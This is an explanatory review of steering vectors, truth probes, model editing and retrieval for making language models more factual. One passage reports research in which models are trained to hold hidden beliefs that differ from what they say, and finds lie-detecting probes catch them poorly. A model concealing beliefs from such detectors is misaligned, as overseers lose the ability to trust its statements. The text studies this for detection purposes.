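Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% is in a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness, although the paper's summary describes it as a gain in truthfulness. Dividing the combined scores by the shares of truthful answers shows that the share of informative answers stayed at about 98% for Alpaca but fell from 93% to 84% for Vicuna. Stronger shifts make the model reply "I have no comment" more often, so the combined score rises and then falls as α increases.

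Li and colleagues also compared methods that used only 5% of the questions. Placing example answers in LLaMA's prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention and 36.1% for fine-tuning. Using the example answers and the intervention together raised the score to 51.4%.

The directions came from TruthfulQA questions other than those in the test, so they might still suit that benchmark more than truth in general. But some of the effect carries over to other sets of factual questions. Without adjustment, the same directions raised LLaMA's multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Tian and colleagues found that the intervention helped less than factuality tuning on biographies.

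### Steering vectors from pairs of examples

A steering vector is a fixed direction added to the model's activations to push the output towards some property. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that two short prompts can be enough to make one. Its method, activation addition, runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, and multiplies the difference by a number that sets the strength. It then adds the result at a chosen position in the user's prompt. GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult when run without the vector, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when the vector was added.

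A vector for weddings, when added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2-XL's texts that contained a wedding word from about 2% to over 90%. The effect on toxicity was much smaller. In OPT, an open model from Meta, the average toxicity score from Perspective API fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. The newer LLaMA-3 scored 0.114 for toxicity without steering and 0.108 with it.

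A single pair of prompts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the property. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair contains the same two-option question and differs only in the final letter, A or B, which selects either the behaviour of interest or its opposite. The vector for a layer is

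v = average of [a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer)]

where a gives the activations at the answer letter. While the model writes, the method adds v, times a multiplier, at every token after the user's prompt. A negative multiplier should suppress the behaviour.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, one that tracks the subject of the text and one that tracks its politeness, and that two pairs of replies gave these values:

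| Pair | Polite reply | Rude reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | (0, −2) | (−1, 4) |
| Average | | | (0, 3) |

The differences in subject cancel out, so the steering vector is (0, 3). Suppose that a new prompt produces the activations (2, −1), and that the second number is the amount by which the later layers score a polite word above a rude one. If these are the only two words, the polite one has a probability of 27%. A multiplier of 1 moves the activations to (2, 2) and raises the probability to 88%, and a multiplier of −1 moves them to (2, −4) and lowers it to 2%. Using pair 1 alone, with a multiplier of 1, would move the activations to (3, 1), which would raise the probability to 73% but also shift the subject.

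### How steering varies from one input to another

Early studies mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each input separately. The researchers used contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of two-option questions and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They tried seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the gap between the scores of the two answer letters. The slope of this line is the "steerability". In the example above, the gap grows by 3 for each unit of the multiplier, so the steerability is 3.

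Steerability varied widely within almost every set of questions. In several sets, the vector pushed nearly half of the inputs in the wrong direction. Such a vector can still appear to work on average. If 55% of inputs had a steerability of 1.5 and 45% had −0.5, the average would be 0.6.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training pairs so that A and B were equally often the positive answer, but some vectors still worked better when the positive answer was A and others when it was B. Whether the positive answer was "Yes" or "No" had a similar effect. Balancing the data therefore did not ensure that a vector captured only the intended behaviour.

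Tan and colleagues also made vectors under one prompt and used them under another that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to work under the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effect was weaker on average. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem in practice because people usually want steering to produce behaviour the model does not already show.

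These failures also matter for the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough distance, so a vector that works near the training examples is weak evidence for a direction that has the same meaning everywhere. If the vector has the opposite effect on some inputs, that is evidence that no such direction exists, or at least that the method didn't find it.

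*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that vectors work better when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations form clearly separate clusters. A developer can check both conditions in advance to spot a vector that may be unreliable. The paper measures the first by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. In the worked example, the two differences have similarities of 0.89 and 0.97 to their average.

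### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

SWAI's advantage over prompting was hard to interpret because the models had not been trained to follow instructions. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2, with two and nine billion weights, and 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, they generated 144 training examples and asked the model to carry out ten unrelated instructions while bringing in the concept. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response with a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

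Wu and colleagues separately tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. The detection score below is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
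| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best, even though Wu and colleagues gave each vector an advantage by trying 14 strengths per concept, choosing the best on half of the instructions and testing it on the other half. The score for prompting also rose with model size, from about 0.7 to 1.07, while the score for the mean difference did not.

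The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A probe can use any feature that separates the two groups, even one that has little influence on what the model writes next. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so the wording alone provided much of the information.

The result for sparse autoencoders is disputed. These networks learn, without labelled examples, to break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor automatic labels for the directions partly explained the low score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled the directions using labelled data and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark, though that would still leave sparse autoencoders behind prompting.

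Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested whether the result depends on how specific the request is. Their benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts from personality, sentiment and language features, divided equally among three levels of detail. For example, level 1 asks the model to express autonomy, level 2 to express it through self-directed choices, and level 3 to use the word "self-authored". A language model rated each response from 0 to 4 on the same three qualities as in AxBench. These are the combined scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three subject areas:

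| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Mean difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS, a trained steering vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

These averages come from the paper's detailed results. Its text gives slightly different averages, including a fall from 2.76 to 0.07 for the mean difference. In both sets, vectors matched prompting on broad goals, and the mean difference failed almost completely when the goal was a particular word. Qwen and Llama models showed the same decline.

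Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains much of prompting's lead on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow. Stronger interventions did not solve the problem, because they made the models less fluent and worse at following instructions. The experiment covers only single replies and one concept at a time.

### Whether a truth direction exists

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, concluded from probes and interventions that sufficiently large models "linearly represent" whether a statement is true. This is a stronger claim than saying that a direction can steer a model towards politeness, which requires only that the direction has that effect. If the claim about truth is correct, a probe might reveal when a model's output contradicts what the model internally represents as true.

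The main objection is that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies truth in its training examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that earlier truth probes failed on simple changes such as negation. A probe that detects truth should also classify "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" as true.

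Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that the activations contain at least two relevant directions. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other reverses for statements that contain a negation. In a simplified version with one number for each direction, the activations are:

| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
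| With "not" | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe trained only on statements without "not" can use either number or both. If it gives them weights of 0.5 and 1, it scores true statements at 1.5 and false ones at −1.5. But it scores a true negated statement at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and a false one at 0.5, so it gets both wrong. Training on both kinds of statement would make it rely on the first number, so a probe's failure on negated statements does not rule out a general truth direction.

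*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) supports this account, with limits. In early layers, the direction that reverses under negation explained more of the variation related to truth than the general direction did (about 38% compared with 10% at layer 7). The general direction became dominant in the middle layers. For arithmetic and some other tasks, however, the probes settled less clearly on a stable direction.

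A probe might also succeed by responding to the wording of statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that sees only the words of each statement. After training on statements such as "51 is larger than 43" and "43 is smaller than 51", the probes judged translations between Spanish and English with 97% accuracy. The wording classifier scored 49%, so wording cannot explain that result. But after training only on "larger than" statements, the probes scored 7% on "smaller than" statements for a model with 13 billion weights and 55% for one with 70 billion. The smaller model's probe had learned a feature that almost always gave the wrong answer on the new statements.

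A more basic problem with methods that search for truth without labels is that they can find some other feature instead. Contrast-consistent search looks for a classifier whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to knowledge can also meet this condition. For example, a classifier could assign 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for every question about Australia, and the reverse for all other questions. The probabilities would always add up to 1, but they would show only whether the question was about Australia. In experiments, such methods found whatever feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods of this kind to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is imitating would know.

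*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason why training on text could nevertheless produce a truth direction. It studies an artificial world in which false statements tend to occur together, as they might in an unreliable article. A model that represents whether the first statement is true can predict the next one better, so training favors storing that information. The simulated model did develop a linear separation between true and false statements. In natural text, however, truth is mixed up with style, topic and how often a claim appears.

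A stricter test needs a model known to believe the opposite of what it says. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Probes that had detected lies in models prompted to lie did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because the beliefs had been selected for being visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

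Good evidence shows that a model's activations often contain information about whether a statement is true, beyond what the statement's wording explains, and that shifting the activations can make the model's answers more truthful. The evidence does not establish that a single direction in the activations works for every subject and kind of statement, or that such a direction represents what the model believes.

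### Multiple-choice gains and free writing

Many steering experiments measure the probability of an answer letter, although users want whole replies. Panickssery and colleagues tested both answer letters and whole replies. The multiple-choice columns give the average probability that Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion weights assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. The free-writing columns give GPT-4's average ratings of how strongly the behaviour appeared in replies from the seven-billion version. The paper describes a rating scale of 1 to 10, but some averages are below 1.

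| Behaviour | Multiple choice: −1 | 0 | +1 | Free writing: −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

The refusal vector changed the multiple-choice answers considerably but had almost no effect on free writing. The sycophancy vector did the reverse. The different model sizes could explain some of this difference, but multiple-choice results are a poor guide to a vector's effect on written replies.

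The same caution applies to comparisons with prompting. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the probability of a hallucinated answer letter from 54% to 42%, while an instruction lowered it to 47%. In free writing, the method adds the vector at every token, and Panickssery and colleagues had to limit its strength because large multipliers made the text worse.

Inference-time intervention had the opposite effect. It raised the share of Alpaca's written answers that were truthful by 34 percentage points, but its multiple-choice accuracy by only 4. The shift evidently changed what Alpaca wrote much more than how it ranked the reference answers. An automatic judge scored the written answers, and in a blind check of LLaMA-7B's answers, Li and colleagues found that the judge slightly overestimated truthfulness.

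## Experiments that rewrite single facts in the model

Model editing changes a few of a model's weights once, so that the model gives a new answer about one fact and otherwise behaves as before. Steering, by contrast, adds something to the model's activations every time it runs. Editing aims to correct an outdated or false fact without the expense of retraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts is a poor substitute, because Gekhman and colleagues found that it can make a model less accurate about facts it had already learned.

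Two early editing methods, KnowledgeEditor and MEND, appeared in 2021. According to the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, each trains a second network to calculate the edit. KnowledgeEditor's network takes a description of the new fact and the weight changes that fine-tuning would make, and outputs changes to several layers. MEND's network converts the fine-tuning changes into a small update. Later methods calculate the edit directly, without a second network.

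### Finding where the model recalls a fact

Besides attention, each layer of a model has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. To find out which parts matter when a model recalls a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, which compares three kinds of run:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the software records all the activations.
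2. The software adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle".
3. The software repeats the noisy run but puts back the original activations at one token in one layer. It does this for each token and layer in turn.

In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If putting back one set of activations makes "Seattle" likely again, those activations carried information that the answer depends on.

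Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the contribution of the feed-forward networks peaked at 6.6 points and that of attention at 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward networks in the middle layers take in the subject's name and output what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention in later layers carries this information to the end of the prompt.

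### One edit, step by step

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats the second weight matrix, W, of a single feed-forward network as a store of keys and values. The key, k, is the list of activations that enters W at the last token of a subject's name. The value is the output, Wk, which encodes properties of the subject.

To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME first needs the tower's key. It places 50 short random texts before the name and averages the resulting activations to get k\*. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome". A penalty discourages any change in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The last step changes the weights:

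Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the new output minus the old one. The matrix C summarises the keys that arise when the model reads a sample of Wikipedia, and its inverse directs the change towards activations that other keys use little. The edited matrix returns exactly v\* for the tower's key and changes the other stored values as little as possible, as measured by least squares.

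A toy example shows the effect of C. Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has two scores, one for "Paris" and one for "Rome". W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 1) and the Louvre's is (1, 0). The first number tends to be large in other keys, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The goal is to swap the tower's two scores.

| | Eiffel Tower: Paris / Rome | Louvre: Paris / Rome |
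|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 3 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| ROME | 1 / 3 | 1.6 / 0.4 |
| The same edit without C | 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 |

Here C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1) and Λ is (−1.6, 1.6), so the edit adds (−0.4, −1.6) to the first row of W and (0.4, 1.6) to the second. The edit is called "rank-one" because both additions are multiples of the same vector, (0.25, 1). The edited W still places the Louvre in Paris, but less strongly than before.

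In the real experiment, the edited model also placed the tower in Rome when prompted about travelling to it from Berlin, and it suggested places in Rome when asked about nearby sights.

### Three measures of an edit

Researchers usually measure whether an edit takes (efficacy), whether it holds when someone words the prompt differently (generalization), and whether unrelated facts stay the same (specificity). For this purpose Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. An edit takes if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. For specificity, the test uses similar subjects for which the old answer is correct, such as other sights in Paris, and checks that the old answer remains the more probable one. These are the results of 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL:

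| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well on all three measures. When Pierre Curie's field was changed to medicine, the model edited with MEND also gave medicine as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, but the model edited with ROME did not. Fifteen volunteers compared texts produced after edits with ROME and with limited fine-tuning, and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

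Comparing only the probabilities of the new and old answers is a lenient test. An edit from "Paris" to "Rome" would pass if the model gave Rome 2% and Paris 1%, even if it gave London 60%. ROME's edits, however, put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and 62.7 points on paraphrases.

### Thousands of edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. For each layer it edits, MEMIT puts the keys of all the new facts into a matrix K₁ and computes

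Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R contains the gaps between the desired and current outputs, and C₀ represents the keys of facts already stored. Unlike ROME, this formula does not force an exact fit. With a single new key of size 1 and a C₀ of 0.25, the change closes 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of the gap. A larger C₀ protects old facts better but weakens the new ones.

MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers, 3 to 8 in the six-billion-weight model GPT-J. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest, so each layer contributes about equally. The researchers inserted 10,000 true answers from zsRE, a question-answering dataset:

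| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEND | 19.4% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

Specificity here means accuracy on unrelated questions. GPT-J got most of these wrong before editing, so MEMIT did almost no measurable damage. ROME destroyed nearly all of the model's unrelated knowledge.

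### Does the location matter?

ROME and MEMIT edit layers selected using causal tracing, and the success of the edits seemed to confirm that those layers store the facts. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different depths, the edits generalized best, on average, in the middle layers that tracing had identified.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, comparing the tracing result for each fact at a given layer with the success of an edit there. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, the two should rise together. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this by only 0.1 percentage points.

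They then varied the task, for example by erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Results were similar with MEMIT, with fine-tuning and on a second dataset.

ROME still worked well as an editing tool in these experiments, achieving over 96% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. The experiments used short factual prompts and two models of at most six billion weights, so results might differ for larger models.

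### Consequences of an edited fact

If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, many other facts would have to change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits that tests whether a model's answers about related facts change after an edit. One edit gives the singer Prince an additional sibling. The edited model should then also name Prince as that person's sibling, and should give the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do. It should answer correctly when the question calls him "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records". It should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister, and its answer about who his mother is should stay the same.

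The three editing methods, tested on five models, changed the target fact but did poorly on most of these criteria. Larger models did better. Edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results, though it also left much room for improvement.

*RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that the models did worst on questions that combine the edited fact with another one, and that performance generally falls as questions require more steps. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still found a significant difference between results on edited facts and on facts that follow from them.

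ROME's design helps to explain these failures. The matrix produces the new value only when it receives something close to the tower's key. A forum post, *But is it really in Rome?*, reports tests with prompts that do not name the tower. Asked about a famous sight in Rome, the edited model wrote about the Colosseum, and prompts about Paris could still produce the Eiffel Tower. Another test in the post changed an actress's mother tongue from French to English. The model gave English when the prompt named her and French when it identified her by one of her films. These are a few hand-picked prompts, mostly on GPT-2, but they agree with the systematic results. Meng and colleagues had already pointed out that edits work in one direction, so "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit.

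### Free answers to real questions

CounterFact replaces true answers with false ones, which is convenient for research but the opposite of correction. The problem with zsRE is that GPT-J already gave the desired answer to about a quarter of the questions before editing, as the table above shows. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, argue that existing test sets did not ensure that the model's answers were false before editing, so high scores afterward are weak evidence that editing corrects hallucinations. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, uses real hallucinations. Besides the three usual measures, it tests whether an edit is robust and whether it carries over to related reasoning.

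In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often editing corrects real errors. They assembled 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and for each model used only those it had answered wrongly. They edited one fact at a time, then let the model answer freely. On Llama-2-7B-chat, six methods had an average success rate of 38.5%. Across three models and three datasets, the same methods scored about 96% on the customary test.

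The questions were only slightly harder than those in older benchmarks, so most of the gap came from the testing method. To find out which features of the method mattered, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. The rows below go from the usual test to a realistic one, and each keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
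|---|---|---|---|
| Customary test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add a task instruction to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

In the third row, the test no longer uses teacher forcing. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a test with teacher forcing supplies "Wilhelm" before it checks the next token, even if the model would have begun with another name, so an early mistake cannot lead to further ones. In the fourth row, a judge replaces a score that gave partial credit for each matching token.

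The largest drop came in the last row. The usual test cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid whatever the model would have written next. One edited model gave the right date for April Fools' Day, "April 1st", and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another kept repeating Röntgen's name. Repetition is more a fault of style than of fact, so the last row probably understates how often the edits successfully changed the fact, but it is closer to what a user would see.

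Scores fell most for WISE and GRACE, two newer methods that keep new facts in added components. On the same questions, WISE dropped from 90.8% to 10.8% and GRACE from 99.8% to zero. The usual test had therefore failed to show which methods were better.

### Repeated edits

A model in use would continually need new corrections. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME and MEMIT to edit one fact after another, making up to 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT on GPT-J. At first, the edits slowly worsened the model's answers about neighbouring subjects. Later the model collapsed, and at the same time the weights of the edited layers moved abruptly away from their original values.

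Yang and colleagues found much the same with free-form answers. After 1,000 single edits, models edited with ROME answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly, and those edited with MEMIT at most 0.2%. Fine-tuning did best, averaging 40.5%, but it spoiled most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT was designed for batches and did better when it received all 1,000 facts together, but no method reached 30% with Llama-3-8B at any batch size. MEMIT's score of 96.7% after 10,000 edits is a poor guide to practical use because it came from a different model and a test without free-form answers.

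Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent this damage with a mathematical guarantee. Let K₀ contain the keys of the facts to preserve. AlphaEdit restricts each weight change Δ to the null space of K₀, meaning that ΔK₀ = 0. Then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

and the outputs for all those keys stay exactly as they were. In the toy example, protecting the Louvre's key (1, 0) means that the edit may act only through the second number. Adding −2 and 2 to the second column of W gives the Eiffel Tower its new scores of 1 and 3, and leaves the Louvre at 2 and 0. According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), the method also penalizes interference with earlier edits and large weight changes.

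This protection can weaken the edit. If the tower's key were (1, 0.1), the change would have to act through the 0.1 alone and be ten times as large, which the penalty on large changes discourages. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) argues that edits to real models also lose strength when their keys overlap heavily with the keys of preserved facts.

The guarantee also depends on an exact null space, which AlphaEdit does not have. It estimates the protected directions once, from a limited sample of keys, and treats directions that those keys rarely use as empty. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured how far the outputs for preserved facts moved when Llama-3-8B was edited with CounterFact. Under AlphaEdit they moved further as the number of edits grew, and often further than under MEMIT, which makes no such guarantee. The paper attributes the collapse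 of models after long series of edits to these accumulated errors. Other methods from 2026 also try to repair the approach, including EvoEdit, which lets the null space change as edits accumulate, according to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026).

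## Experiments that give the model documents to work from

A developer can give a model a new fact by putting it in the prompt instead of editing the model's weights. Cohen and colleagues found that this worked better than the editing methods they tested. Retrieval software automates this step by searching a collection for documents related to the question and adding them to the model's input. The developer can then update the system by replacing a document, and a reader can check the answer against its source.

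### Retrieval-augmented generation

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name, often shortened to RAG. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turns each passage z into a list of numbers, or vector, d(z), and another turns the question x into a vector q(x). The software multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A higher total means a closer match, so it keeps the passages with the highest totals (5 or 10 of them during training) and gives each a weight:

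P(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

BART, a language model with 400 million weights, then reads the question together with each passage. The probability of an answer y is a weighted average over the retrieved passages:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, the question's vector is (2, 1), and the software retrieves three passages. All the figures are invented.

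| Passage | Vector | Match | Weight | Probability of "1932" | Probability of "1923" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | (1, 0) | 2 | 67% | 95% | 2% |
| Tourist leaflet with the wrong year | (0, 1) | 1 | 24% | 30% | 65% |
| Article on the Opera House | (1, −2) | 0 | 9% | 50% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | | | 75% | 18% |

Nobody has to label the right passage. Training makes the correct answer more probable, and it can do this by shifting weight towards passages that support that answer, here from the leaflet to the encyclopedia. Lewis and colleagues trained BART and the question network together but kept the passage network fixed, so they didn't have to recompute 21 million vectors.

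This version calculates the probability of the whole answer from each passage, then takes the weighted average. A second version takes the weighted average separately for each token, so an answer can combine passages. Suppose two passages have equal weight, and an answer has two tokens. One passage gives the tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. The first version gives the answer a probability of 9%, because each passage makes one of the tokens unlikely. In the second version, each token has an average probability of 50%, so the answer has a probability of 50% × 50%, or 25%.

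On Natural Questions, RAG matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5, a model with 11 billion weights that answered without retrieving documents. The two systems differ in too many ways for this to isolate the effect of retrieval. A closer comparison tested BART with retrieval (RAG) and without it. Both versions wrote clues in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and people compared 452 pairs. They judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and plain BART's in 7.1%.

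### WebGPT

RAG searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia once per question. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll, and save quotations from a page. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the question and its saved quotations.

The team first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser, then collected about 21,500 human comparisons of two answers and used most of them to train a reward model. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

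Most questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues trust the 56% figure more, because both sets of answers in that comparison came with sources the judges could check, and because many Reddit questions had attracted only a few low-effort replies.

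Choosing among many answers clearly helped, since judges preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. The evidence on search is weaker, because no version of the model had the same training without a browser. The team also didn't measure hallucination on ELI5 directly, because judges found subtle cases hard to spot. The remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, and Nakano and colleagues warned that citations could lead users to trust such answers too much.

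### GopherCite

A link to a long web page leaves most of the checking to the reader. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that gives a short answer followed by a page title and a quotation. While the model writes the quotation, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from a retrieved page, much as a grammar enforces a format. The quotation is therefore always genuine, but it may not prove the answer.

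GopherCite sends the user's question to Google unchanged, writes up to 64 answers from the results, each with a supporting quotation, and picks one with a reward model trained on human judgements. Raters judged whether each chosen answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to show that all of it was true. On 115 short factual questions from Natural Questions, 80% of answers passed both tests, close to the 83.5% for the dataset's own human-selected answers and evidence. On 121 questions from ELI5, 67% passed both.

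These sets are small, so the results have margins of error of 6 to 7 percentage points. The team also chose the number of sampled answers by comparing results on the same questions, which slightly inflates the headline figures. As with WebGPT, selecting from several sampled answers made a large difference. The model that reached 80% on the short questions passed only 50% of the time with its first answer.

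The reward model also let the system decline. If even the best answer scored below a threshold, GopherCite replied "I don't know". When it attempted 70% of the questions, the share of attempted answers that passed rose to about 90% on the short questions and 80% on ELI5. Out of every 100 questions, that means roughly:

| Policy | Short questions: passed / failed / declined | ELI5: passed / failed / declined |
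|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 80 / 20 / 0 | 67 / 33 / 0 |
| Decline the 30 least certain | 63 / 7 / 30 | 56 / 14 / 30 |

On the short questions, declining to answer removed 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones. On ELI5 it removed 19 bad answers and 11 good ones, so abstaining was more worthwhile where the system failed more often.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

An answer can fail because the search missed the right passage, the model did not follow the passage it had, or the cited source does not support what the model wrote.

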